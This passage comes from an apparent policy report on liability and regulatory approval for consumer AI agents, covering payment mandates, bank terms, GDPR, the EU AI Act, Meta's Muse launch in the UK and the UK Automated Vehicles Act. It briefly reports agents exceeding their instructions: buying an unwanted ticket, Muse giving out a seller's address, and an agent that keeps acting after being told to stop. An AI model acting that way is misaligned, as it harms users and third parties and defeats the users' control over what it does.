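The protocol offers less protection against honest misunderstandings. Its standard conditions cover the merchant, items, price, means of payment, payment date and, for repeat purchases, the frequency and total budget. They don't cover the travel date or the right to a refund, although developers can define more conditions. If the traveller's mandate named only the airline and the $400 limit, the Sunday ticket would meet its conditions, but if it listed the Friday flight as the only acceptable item, the merchant would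 have to reject the Sunday one.

The agent drafts the mandate, however, and the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If it had misread the date, it could have listed the Sunday flight and asked the traveller to approve that. She would have had a decent chance of spotting the error, since she knows which day the wedding is. Someone approving the purchase of an unfamiliar financial product would find an error much harder to spot.

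In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved and what each party saw. They could count against the user, because a signed mandate for the Sunday flight would make it hard for her to argue that she never agreed to it. The specification does not cover how to resolve disputes or how long the parties must keep the records.

### The card networks' rules

According to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026), an alert on Mondaq, Visa's framework for agent payments dates from 18 April 2026 and requires a company that offers an agent that makes payments to register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records of the transaction. Visa's *Security and Trust* page describes tokens that work only for a specific agent, and separate identifiers that let banks apply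 different risk checks to agent purchases.

Visa's rules seem to hold users responsible for an agent's mistakes. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, by the AI company TinyFish, quotes them as making cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It says that companies must keep order confirmations for 120 days, but that these do not show why the agent chose one option over another. TinyFish also found no category for agent purchases in the public dispute guides of Visa or Mastercard. Its *Four Stories About the Same Purchase* points out that the company providing the agent passes on the user's instructions but has no role in approving or settling the payment. The company that knows most about the request therefore takes no part when the bank decides whether to pay.

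To address the evidence problem, Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it in March 2026. AlgeriaTech reports that the system links the customer's identity, their original instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. Mastercard is building it into its agent payments. This record comes closest to preserving the evidence the Boston traveller would need, but only if the "original instructions" include what she wrote on Monday as well as her one-line request on Tuesday.

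Better evidence does not decide who should pay. Card networks sometimes use a liability shift, a rule that moves the loss from one party to another when a payment meets certain security standards. No such shift exists yet for agent payments, according to *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* by the payment processor Worldpay. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named it as the only credit card provider offering this kind of protection.

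### Who bears the loss under US payment rules

US law limits customers' losses from unauthorised payments. If they notify their bank or card issuer properly, their liability is typically capped at $50 for a credit card and $500 for a debit card, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. In payment law, "authorised" means permitted by the customer, not by a public authority. The caps therefore don't help someone whose agent has exceeded its instructions if the payment still counts as authorised, and *The Next AI Frontier* suggests that it usually does.

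| Payment | Main rules | If the agent exceeds its instructions | Who usually bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debit card or electronic transfer from a consumer account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes that the customer authorised the payment if they gave the agent their credentials, unless they had told the bank that the permission was over | Customer |
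| Credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the customer can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | Customer, or the merchant if the dispute succeeds |
| Wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | Customer |

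If the Boston traveller had used a debit card, she would probably have no claim against her bank. With a credit card, she could argue that she never accepted the Sunday ticket, but the argument is not strong because the airline supplied exactly what the agent ordered. If she won, the card issuer would credit her account and could recover the money from the airline through a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. The airline would then pay for a mistake it could not have detected.

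Banks are trying to make clear in their terms that customers authorise what their AI agents do. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's online terms have treated every transaction an AI agent initiates as authorised by the customer and disclaimed any duty to monitor agents. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report, adds that customers are responsible even for acts beyond the agent's mandate, and must keep proof that they withdrew its permission. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on. The National Law Review reports that under JPMorgan Chase's new terms, effective 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does.

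These terms may not always be enforceable. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that a bank's warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection. For example, demanding proof that a customer has withdrawn permission, after the customer has already notified the bank, might conflict with Regulation E.

None of these rules settles whether the user can recover the money from the deployer. According to the alert on Mondaq, this depends on common law and the facts of each case, including what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Hill's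 *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (2026) reports that product liability might let users sue despite an agent's terms of service.

### Why permission may not be enough

Even a perfect record of permission shows only that the user agreed. Whether the agreement makes the action acceptable is partly a moral question.

Consent normally requires at least partly understanding what you are agreeing to. A signature on a hospital form means little if the patient doesn't know what the operation involves. Most people understand what it means to let someone use their bank account, but probably few would guess that sharing a password with an agent can make them legally responsible for all of its mistakes. Robb chose "always allow" and still expected Muse to ask before it gave out personal details.

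Lay users also have trouble foreseeing how an agent will pursue a goal. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University quoted in Realtid, observes that consumers approve goals and not every click. The traveller approved a trip to a wedding, but she could hardly have agreed to the Sunday ticket, because it would never have occurred to her that an agent might buy it.

Even a fully informed user cannot consent on behalf of third parties who never chose the agent, such as the buyer who came to Robb's door.

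### The case for personal autonomy

The main reply is that adults are entitled to take risks with their own money and time, even risks that other people think are foolish. They need to understand roughly how badly things could go, but they don't have to foresee every step. Someone who hires an estate agent cannot predict how each negotiation will go, yet people still consider the arrangement valid.

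A firm spending limit makes this much easier. The traveller could not have predicted which ticket her agent would choose, but she could easily understand that it might waste up to $400. If she could afford that and preferred the risk to spending an hour comparing flights, there seems to be little reason to stop her.

A rule that users must be able to check an agent's work would exclude many of the people who benefit most from using one. South and colleagues note that some people use agents because they cannot deal with online services themselves.

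Institutions that offer to protect users may have other interests. Banks cited security when they acted against outside agents in October 2026, and the security risks are real. But agents could also move customers' savings from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A customer who moved $10,000 would earn at least $320 more a year.

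The autonomy argument is convincing for small, capped losses that fall on the user. The comparison with an estate agent is weaker when more is at stake, because an estate agent owes the client legal duties and can be sued, while the user of an AI agent may have only an uncertain claim against the deployer. If a company promises to cover the agent's mistakes, as American Express has done, the user has less to lose and needs to understand less before agreeing.

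Some losses have no obvious cap. A spending limit does not protect a user from a leaked address or a dangerous combination of medicines. A patient's permission does not make a bad prescription safer. Patients may still choose to take risks with their own health, but they need someone to explain those risks first.

A user's autonomy covers only their own affairs, so it also does not answer the objection about third parties, such as friends whose private messages an agent can read in the user's inbox.

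## Which actions need approval from outside

Some actions seem to need approval from someone besides the user. But hardly anyone wants an official to approve restaurant bookings, so the law has to specify which actions need outside approval.

Lawmakers and regulators have four main ways to decide which actions need outside approval. They can consider how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it, whether it has legal effect, whether it appears on an official list of uses, or whether it already requires a licence. These tests would give quite different answers if a user asked an agent to book a table for six, cancel a home insurance policy, apply for a £5,000 loan and email their doctor a list of the medicines they take.

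| Errand | Size and reversibility of harm | Legal effect (GDPR Article 22) | Listed use (EU AI Act) | Regulated activity (UK finance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant booking | Small and easy to undo | Probably too slight to count | Not listed | Not regulated, though starting a bank payment may be |
| Cancelled insurance | Anything from nothing to the price of a house | Clear legal effect | Not listed | Unclear for cancelling alone, but arranging a new policy is regulated |
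| Loan application | Moderate and partly reversible | The lender's decision counts, the application probably doesn't | The lender's credit assessment is listed, filling in the form isn't | May be credit broking |
| Email to a doctor | Depends on the contents | No legal effect, but possibly a significant one | Not listed, unless the software also assesses symptoms | Outside financial regulation |

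### Size and reversibility of harm

Consumers seem to distinguish between low-risk and consequential actions. *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (Lewis Silkin, 2026), a law firm's summary of UK regulators' work, cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Consumers also worried far more about an unauthorised payment that they couldn't reverse than about a bad café recommendation. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), a blog post for the UK's data protection regulator, gives a restaurant reservation as an example of a low-risk task.

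The other errands are harder to classify, because the same action can be harmless or disastrous. Cancelling an insurance policy is harmless if the user has already bought a better one, but if they haven't, they could lose their home after a fire. An email that lists someone's medicines is routine unless the agent leaves out a blood thinner. The loan is somewhat easier, since UK borrowers can usually withdraw within 14 days if they repay the money with interest, but the application may still stay on their credit record.

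A regulator therefore cannot use an action's name alone to decide whether it needs outside approval. Someone has to judge the circumstances each time, and the agent may not know them. The user knows more about their own life but may not understand why the blood thinner matters.

A spending cap can remove much of this difficulty when only money is at stake, but it cannot limit the harm from an action such as emailing a doctor. In November 2026, an AI agent bought nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's in a regulatory sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that the agent paid under a mandate, agreed with Lloyds Bank, that limited its spending per transaction and per month, and that it never received the account's security details. The possible loss was therefore limited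 to a known sum, whatever the agent did.

### Legal effect

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

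Article 22 is aimed at institutions that make decisions about people, whereas an agent makes decisions for its user. In the loan errand, it covers the lender's computer but probably not the agent that filled in the form, because an application doesn't commit anyone to a loan. Cancelling the insurance clearly has a legal effect, but the article allows it if the user explicitly consented to letting the agent manage their policies, and the user then again relies on their own permission. The email has no legal effect, although it could do the most harm of the four.

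Article 22 is more useful against token supervision. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a user's quick tap on "approve" might not turn an agent's choice into a human one, though the case was about lenders, not consumer agents.

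The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Neither version requires an authority to examine the system before its first decision. The person affected has to notice that something has gone wrong and then object.

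### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act normally treats a system as high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, recruitment, border control and access to essential services such as credit. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or helps keep one safe, and that product needs an independent assessment.

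None of the four errands is itself on the list. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it does not cover an agent that cancels a customer's home insurance. An agent that fills in a loan form is not listed either, although it might be if it first assessed whether the user was creditworthy. Software that only sends the email would not be a medical device, but it could well be one if it also read the user's symptoms and decided how urgently they needed a doctor.

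General-purpose agents are hard to classify with any list of uses. Under the Act, a system's intended use is the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider of an agent that can do almost anything on a website may therefore be able to keep it off the list by not offering it for listed uses.

Before selling a system that counts as high-risk under the Act, providers must find and reduce the risks, control the quality of the data, document how the system works, make it keep logs, write instructions for deployers, reach a suitable level of accuracy and security, and design the system for human oversight. They must then assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, register the system in an EU database. After the sale, they must monitor the system, correct faults and report serious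 incidents.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have started.

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from | Who checks before sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
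| Annex III uses other than biometrics | 2 December 2027 | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | An independent body, unless the provider has followed official standards and chooses to assess itself |
| Annex I products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 | Usually an independent body, though some product laws let manufacturers rely on official standards |

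For most listed uses, the provider assesses the system itself, and no outsider approves it before release. The provider can also decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. It must then write down its reasons before release and register the system, and an authority may ask to see the assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, which probably rules it out for many agents that analyse a user's finances.

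National authorities do most of the checking after release. The EU's AI Office takes over, with some exceptions, when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It would probably supervise a high-risk agent that Meta built on its own model.

### Activities that already need a licence

In the UK, Parliament has defined a set of regulated financial activities, and a firm that carries out one of them without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence. Lawyers call the boundary of these activities the regulatory perimeter. According to The Paypers, the activities that might bring an agent inside it include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

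This approach works well for the loan. If an agent explains what an interest rate is, its deployer probably needs no authorisation. If it recommends a lender and helps the user to apply, the deployer may be acting as a credit broker and need authorisation, as a human broker would. The user cannot waive this requirement, whereas under Article 22 the user's permission can be enough.

Arranging an insurance policy or advising someone to buy one is a regulated activity, but cancelling one on request is harder to classify, even though it may leave the user much worse off. An email to a doctor is outside the FCA's remit, so its risks are covered only by medical device law or data protection law, if either applies.

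Other fields have their own activity tests. The law firm Ashurst warns that an agent that gathers information from several websites could count as a search engine under UK online safety law. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users come across illegal content such as fraud. An agent that compares six restaurants' websites before booking a table might therefore face more regulation for the comparison than for the booking.

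This kind of authorisation is also mainly about the firm. The FCA looks at the firm's resources, managers and plans, but nobody has to show that a particular agent fills in loan forms correctly.

### Certifying one task at a time

The proposal *Delegation Rights* would fill part of this gap by certifying agents for particular tasks. A certificate for comparing products would not allow an agent to pay for one.

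The developer of an AI agent that handles insurance might seek separate certificates for comparing, buying and cancelling policies. An examiner could test each task far more easily than an agent that does everything. For cancellation, the examiner could set up hundreds of accounts, some with no replacement policy, and count how often the agent left a customer uninsured. Separate certificates would also suit the many people who trust AI to compare prices but don't want it to place an order.

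Deployers would have to enforce the limits in software, for example by giving the comparison agent credentials that a payment service will reject.

Tasks can interact, however. Muse might pass separate tests for reading a seller's pickup details and for answering buyers' messages, and still give out an address, as it did in Robb's sale. Examiners would have to test combinations as well as single tasks, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as tasks are added.

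It is also hard to know how finely to divide tasks. "Send an email" covers both a lunch invitation and a list of medicines for a doctor. Splitting it by recipient and subject would help, but the software would then have to recognise medical emails. Task certificates are probably much better suited to payments, insurance and prescriptions, where the actions pass through a few well-defined systems, than to ordinary correspondence.

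### How Muse came to the UK

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, about two months after the US release. No authority had to approve Muse as a whole, but several had a say in what Meta released.

The four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commission (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. According to Lewis Silkin, the regulators asked businesses to consider how users give an agent permission, how anyone can tell that an agent is acting, who is responsible for mistakes and how consumers can put them right.

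The DRCF (2026) published a letter that the four regulators sent on 16 November to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that the regulators expected firms to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against them. They also wanted to hear early from banks, telecoms companies and others that were considering deals with agent providers. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He adds that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, so neither the regulators' plans nor the ministers' might cover an application for benefits.

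The CMA (2026) treats Muse like any other product under consumer law, so Meta must describe it clearly and offer fair terms. After several weeks of talks, Meta changed its UK terms, which now commit the company to using "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to WIRED's reporting in Media Drum World. The terms still warn that Muse may get things wrong.

Elbalad News' *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic summary of Politico's comparison, gives the main differences between the new terms and the American ones. Meta generally caps its liability to US users at $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud, while the UK terms contain no cap. UK law already requires reasonable skill and care in consumer contracts for services, so part of the change only states a duty Meta already had. No court has yet decided what that duty means for an agent's mistakes.

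**Reporting to the data regulator.** Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme will let the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. The ICO can therefore learn about problems that no user has complained of. Meta's own employees had found some such problems. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that Muse had sent a message containing random bank balances. Most of the problems in that report apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. Because the scheme is voluntary, Meta can presumably stop reporting, and the ICO would then have to rely on its ordinary legal powers.

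**Financial authorisation.** The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Whether a provider needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the business calls itself a technology provider. The Paypers reports that the FCA will intervene if necessary against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation, and that it expects to keep assessing agents as they change. The FCA also told regulated firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA followed up on 30 November with examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

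The FCA named no company, but the perimeter seems to have shaped the UK version of Muse. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that this version, unlike the American one, cannot see bank balances, investments or mortgage details, so it cannot offer financial guidance based on them. Meta says it will connect Muse to UK banking only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. But Muse does help to renew car insurance, which could also be close to the perimeter, depending on how it does this.

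The FCA would have liked to test Muse before its launch. Media Drum World reports that Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, told WIRED that Meta had declined a test in the FCA's sandbox. Such tests usually take weeks or months to plan, and Payne said that Meta had told the FCA about the launch only in the previous month. Meta said that it had "engaged constructively" with the relevant regulators. The weakness of voluntary testing is that companies can lawfully decline it, as Meta did. The pizza agent, which had a firm spending cap, did go through the sandbox.

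### Drift

Suppose Muse meets every requirement at launch, and a month later Meta releases an update that lets it apply for loans, read a new kind of data or skip a confirmation. Its name, icon and general purpose would stay the same, but it might now need authorisation. This is drift, in which an agent crosses a legal threshold through a series of changes, none of which looks like a new product launch.

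Legal 500 describes how an assistant's role could expand in finance. The assistant first helps users understand their household spending, then recommends credit products, and later helps with applications. At some point its provider may have become a credit broker. An agent's access to data can expand too. An agent that gains access to a user's inbox also begins to process the personal data of everyone who has written to that user, most of whom will never have used the service.

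Removing a confirmation step is a harder case. If a user must approve each purchase, the deployer can say that the user made the decision. Without that step, the agent decides, which may change the legal position even though the agent can do nothing new. But users may be no less safe. When Anthropic replaced most of its coding agent's permission requests with an automated check, it had evidence that the check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A sensible rule would treat removing a confirmation as a reason to reassess the agent, and would let the deployer show that the replacement works better.

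Agents can also drift when nobody adds or removes a feature. A deployer may switch to a newer model that pursues the same goals by different means, or a user may connect another account or choose "always allow" again. Malcolm's post recognises that changing permissions create security risks. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027 and meanwhile advises users to check their settings regularly. That is good advice, but it relies on lay users to notice gradual changes, and they use agents so that they can pay less attention.

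EU law deals with drift partly through a grace period. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model under the old rules. A significant change to the design ends this protection and brings in all the high-risk duties. This is easy to apply to a lift component that stays the same for twenty years, but a company that updates its agent every few weeks must repeatedly decide whether a change is significant, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't. After the grace period, a provider must carry out a new assessment if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but the provider is usually the first to judge whether a modification is substantial.

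Businesses that connect to someone else's agent can protect themselves by contract. A retailer might let an agent check order status but reserve the right to approve a later feature that requests refunds. Legal 500 suggests naming in advance the changes that require approval, such as a new category of data, a new outside service or the removal of a confirmation. Marks & Spencer and easyJet have lawyers who can negotiate such terms, but lay users have to accept an update or stop using the agent.

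Regulators could use the same triggers. Developers could also release capabilities incrementally so that others can monitor them in real time, an idea from the DRCF's work reported by the law firm Wiggin. Meta's decision to leave banking out of the first UK version has a similar effect. Task certificates would help too, because even a small update that let an agent make payments would require a new certificate.

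### Approval beforehand or law afterwards

The UK has mostly chosen to apply existing law. According to Freshfields (2026), the FCA does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI, and *The Mills Review*, its study of how AI could change consumer finance by 2030 and beyond, does not recommend any. Existing law already requires advance authorisation for activities within the financial perimeter, but most of what Muse does is subject only to general law, which applies after something has gone wrong.

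In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation using four questions that work well for AI agents: who knows most about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay, whether it will face a claim, and what each system costs to run.

One reason to prefer general law to prior approval is that Meta knows far more about Muse than any official does. Officials who had to list in advance everything a general-purpose agent may do would forbid useful things and miss dangerous ones. Prior approval also causes delay. The Mills Review estimates that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If agents can help with this, delaying them costs people money.

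A large company such as Meta could compensate a great many people, but a small start-up whose agent wrongly cancelled thousands of insurance policies probably could not. Even a large company cannot fully compensate for some harms, such as a death or the release of a private address.

General law's greatest weakness for lay users is that the deployer may never face a claim. People who cannot check an agent's work often won't know that it has harmed them, just as confident programmers missed hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Someone whose agent chooses a slightly worse energy tariff every year will probably never complain, and even someone who notices may find that the deployer holds the evidence. Regulators can partly make up for this because they can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking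 consumer law. But it has to discover the breach first, and by then a fault in a popular agent may have affected many thousands of people.

The case for prior approval is strongest when nobody can undo or pay for the harm, when it falls on people who never chose the agent, or when its victims are unlikely to notice it. Restaurant bookings have none of these features. Cancelling insurance can cause harm that goes unnoticed, since people usually discover they are uninsured only when they make a claim. For purchases under a spending cap, general law and a good refund policy are probably enough.

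The activities that require a licence should be chosen based on their consequences, but consequences vary too much for a company to use them to judge whether its agent needs approval in a given case. Companies can instead check whether the agent is carrying out a licensed activity. This test is clearer, and it applies regardless of whether the user consents or how the provider markets the agent. The UK already does something similar for loans and payments. It has no equivalent for much of what agents will do in people's inboxes, where a harmful email, such as one that leaves out a blood thinner, looks much like any other.

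## How automated vehicles are authorised to carry people who are not driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out how a vehicle in Great Britain can be authorised to drive itself and who has which duties when it does. Parliament wrote the Act for people who are not watching the road, so it is a useful model for AI agents whose users cannot supervise them.

Most of the scheme is not running yet. The official text of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still marks Part 1, which covers authorisation, as "prospective", meaning not in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In October 2026 officials still had to analyse the responses to a draft of the principles, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a statement from the technology trade body techUK. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from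 the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports that ministers expect the full framework by late 2027.

Some smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act took effect in 2026. Since January, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). A permit scheme for passenger services followed on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). A permit lets a firm carry passengers in self-driving vehicles without the usual taxi, private hire or bus licences. Applications opened a week later, but London's first robotaxi service, which offers the British company Wayve's cars through Uber, runs under private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver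 in the seat*). The Act shows how a scheme for people who don't supervise could fit together, but there are no results yet to show that it works.

### The self-driving test

To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature meant to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately.

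A car that is safe only because someone is watching it therefore fails the test for authorisation. The person in the driving seat is still the driver, with all of a driver's duties, however much the software helps. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, whose four-year review led to the Act, had concluded that a person in a self-driving vehicle should not need to monitor it. Safety then doesn't depend on that person watching closely, which Anthropic's testers failed to do when they let most of the dangerous commands through.

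A vehicle can drive "safely" and "legally" without driving perfectly. It must reach "an acceptably safe standard" and have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A traffic infraction is anything that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a person were in control. Some driving offences depend on what the driver knew or intended, but the Act disregards knowledge and intent because software has no state of mind.

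The result also depends on where and when the vehicle will drive itself. The same car could pass on dry motorways and fail in a crowded city centre.

### The careful and competent driver

The safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes matching these drivers' safety as the minimum standard. It treats this as stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

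Most of the draft's ten principles describe behaviour that an examiner could observe. For example, vehicles should follow the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and obey the emergency services. The agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles have already adapted driving examiners' framework, initially to assess vehicles for pilot schemes.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Pilot fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results for some time, and collision figures are available only after the authorisation decision. Human performance may not be the right measure for a machine, but a standard that describes behaviour lets examiners test a vehicle before it has driven millions of miles. The drawback is that they must judge how careful a vehicle has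 to be. techUK supports the approach but has asked for further guidance on applying it.

One principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group. This protects people who never chose the technology. A fleet that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists, for example, would be hard to defend.

### The company that answers for the driving

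The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle that passes the test and meets the other requirements. The authorisation specifies which feature may drive, how to switch it on and off, and where and in what conditions it meets the test. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the official explanatory notes, explains that it is authorisation that changes the legal responsibility for the vehicle's behaviour.

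Much of that responsibility goes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which every authorised vehicle must have at all times. This will probably be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. The entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Transport, explains that good financial standing includes being able to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life.

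A public register will name the entity for each authorisation, so an injured pedestrian can find out who is responsible. If a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the Act lets the minister fine the entity, order it to prevent similar infractions or make it compensate road users, including for annoyance. The minister can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The entity's continuing duty should help with drift, because a vehicle that passed at launch must still pass after every update. But the Department for Transport has not decided which updates should require a new authorisation, and it asked respondents for their views.

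### Journeys with nobody in charge

Some vehicles will carry only passengers, or nobody. For these journeys the Act provides for a second responsible party, a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems on the way, such as a taxi breaking down in a tunnel or a passenger falling ill. According to the Department for Transport, this will require monitoring the vehicles and may include sending help or assisting the software remotely. The same company may be both the self-driving entity and the operator.

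Passengers on these journeys need no driving licence and have no duty to watch the road. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight will be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. But the Act gives a defence to anyone who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the oversight was missing. Someone who booked a ride from an operator whose licence had secretly lapsed should therefore be safe from conviction.

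Each taxi licensing authority in the area must also consent before the government grants a permit for a taxi-like service, though the law assumes consent if an authority doesn't reply within six weeks. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for consent, including congestion, accessibility and the safeguarding of passengers. A self-driving taxi service could be unsuitable for a city on such grounds even if its vehicles passed every driving test.

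### The user-in-charge

Other vehicles will drive themselves for part of a journey and need a person to drive the rest. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in a position to take control is called the "user-in-charge".

| | Driver | User-in-charge | Passenger with nobody in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must watch the road | Yes | No | No |
| Needs a driving licence | Yes | Yes | No |
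| Must stay awake | Yes | Yes, according to the Department for Transport | No |
| Must take over on request | Already in control | Yes | No |
| Who answers for the driving | The driver | The self-driving entity | The self-driving entity |

A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the self-driving entity is responsible. The immunity can continue after the person takes over. If the software hands back control a moment before a crash that no careful and competent driver could have avoided, the person commits no driving offence.

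In other respects, the law still treats a user-in-charge as the driver. The Department for Transport says they must be sober and stay in the driving seat. They may watch the vehicle's built-in screen, which switches off when they need to take over, but they may not use a phone. They remain liable for unpaid tolls and, if they choose to leave the vehicle, for where it is parked. They also commit an offence if they turn on the self-driving feature when the vehicle is obviously dangerous.

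Someone can fulfil most of these duties without watching the road, such as paying tolls and limiting how much they drink before setting off. A user loses the immunity if they deliberately interfere with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions. A user who could not reasonably have known that the minister had suspended the authorisation keeps the immunity.

A user-in-charge holds a driving licence, which is evidence of training, and so is not really a lay user. The lay user under the Act is the passenger on a journey with no user-in-charge. The Act requires an operator for that journey instead of requiring the passenger to take over.

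### Requests to take over

A vehicle asks for a human driver by issuing a "transition demand". The Act requires the minister to make rules designed to ensure that:

1. anyone who could legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including disabled people;
2. they have enough time to prepare and take control;
3. the vehicle drives safely and legally in the meantime;
4. it gives another warning when the time runs out; and
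5. it deals safely with the situation if nobody takes over.

The Act does not say how much time a person must have to resume driving. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, after which the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop if the person has not taken over. The newer draft UN regulation sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their choice. The draft safety principles leave the handover to other rules. The handover may be the weakest part of the scheme, since a person who has spent an hour watching a film has to understand an unfamiliar situation in seconds. The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on whether people can safely resume driving after they have disengaged, and whether they need special training.

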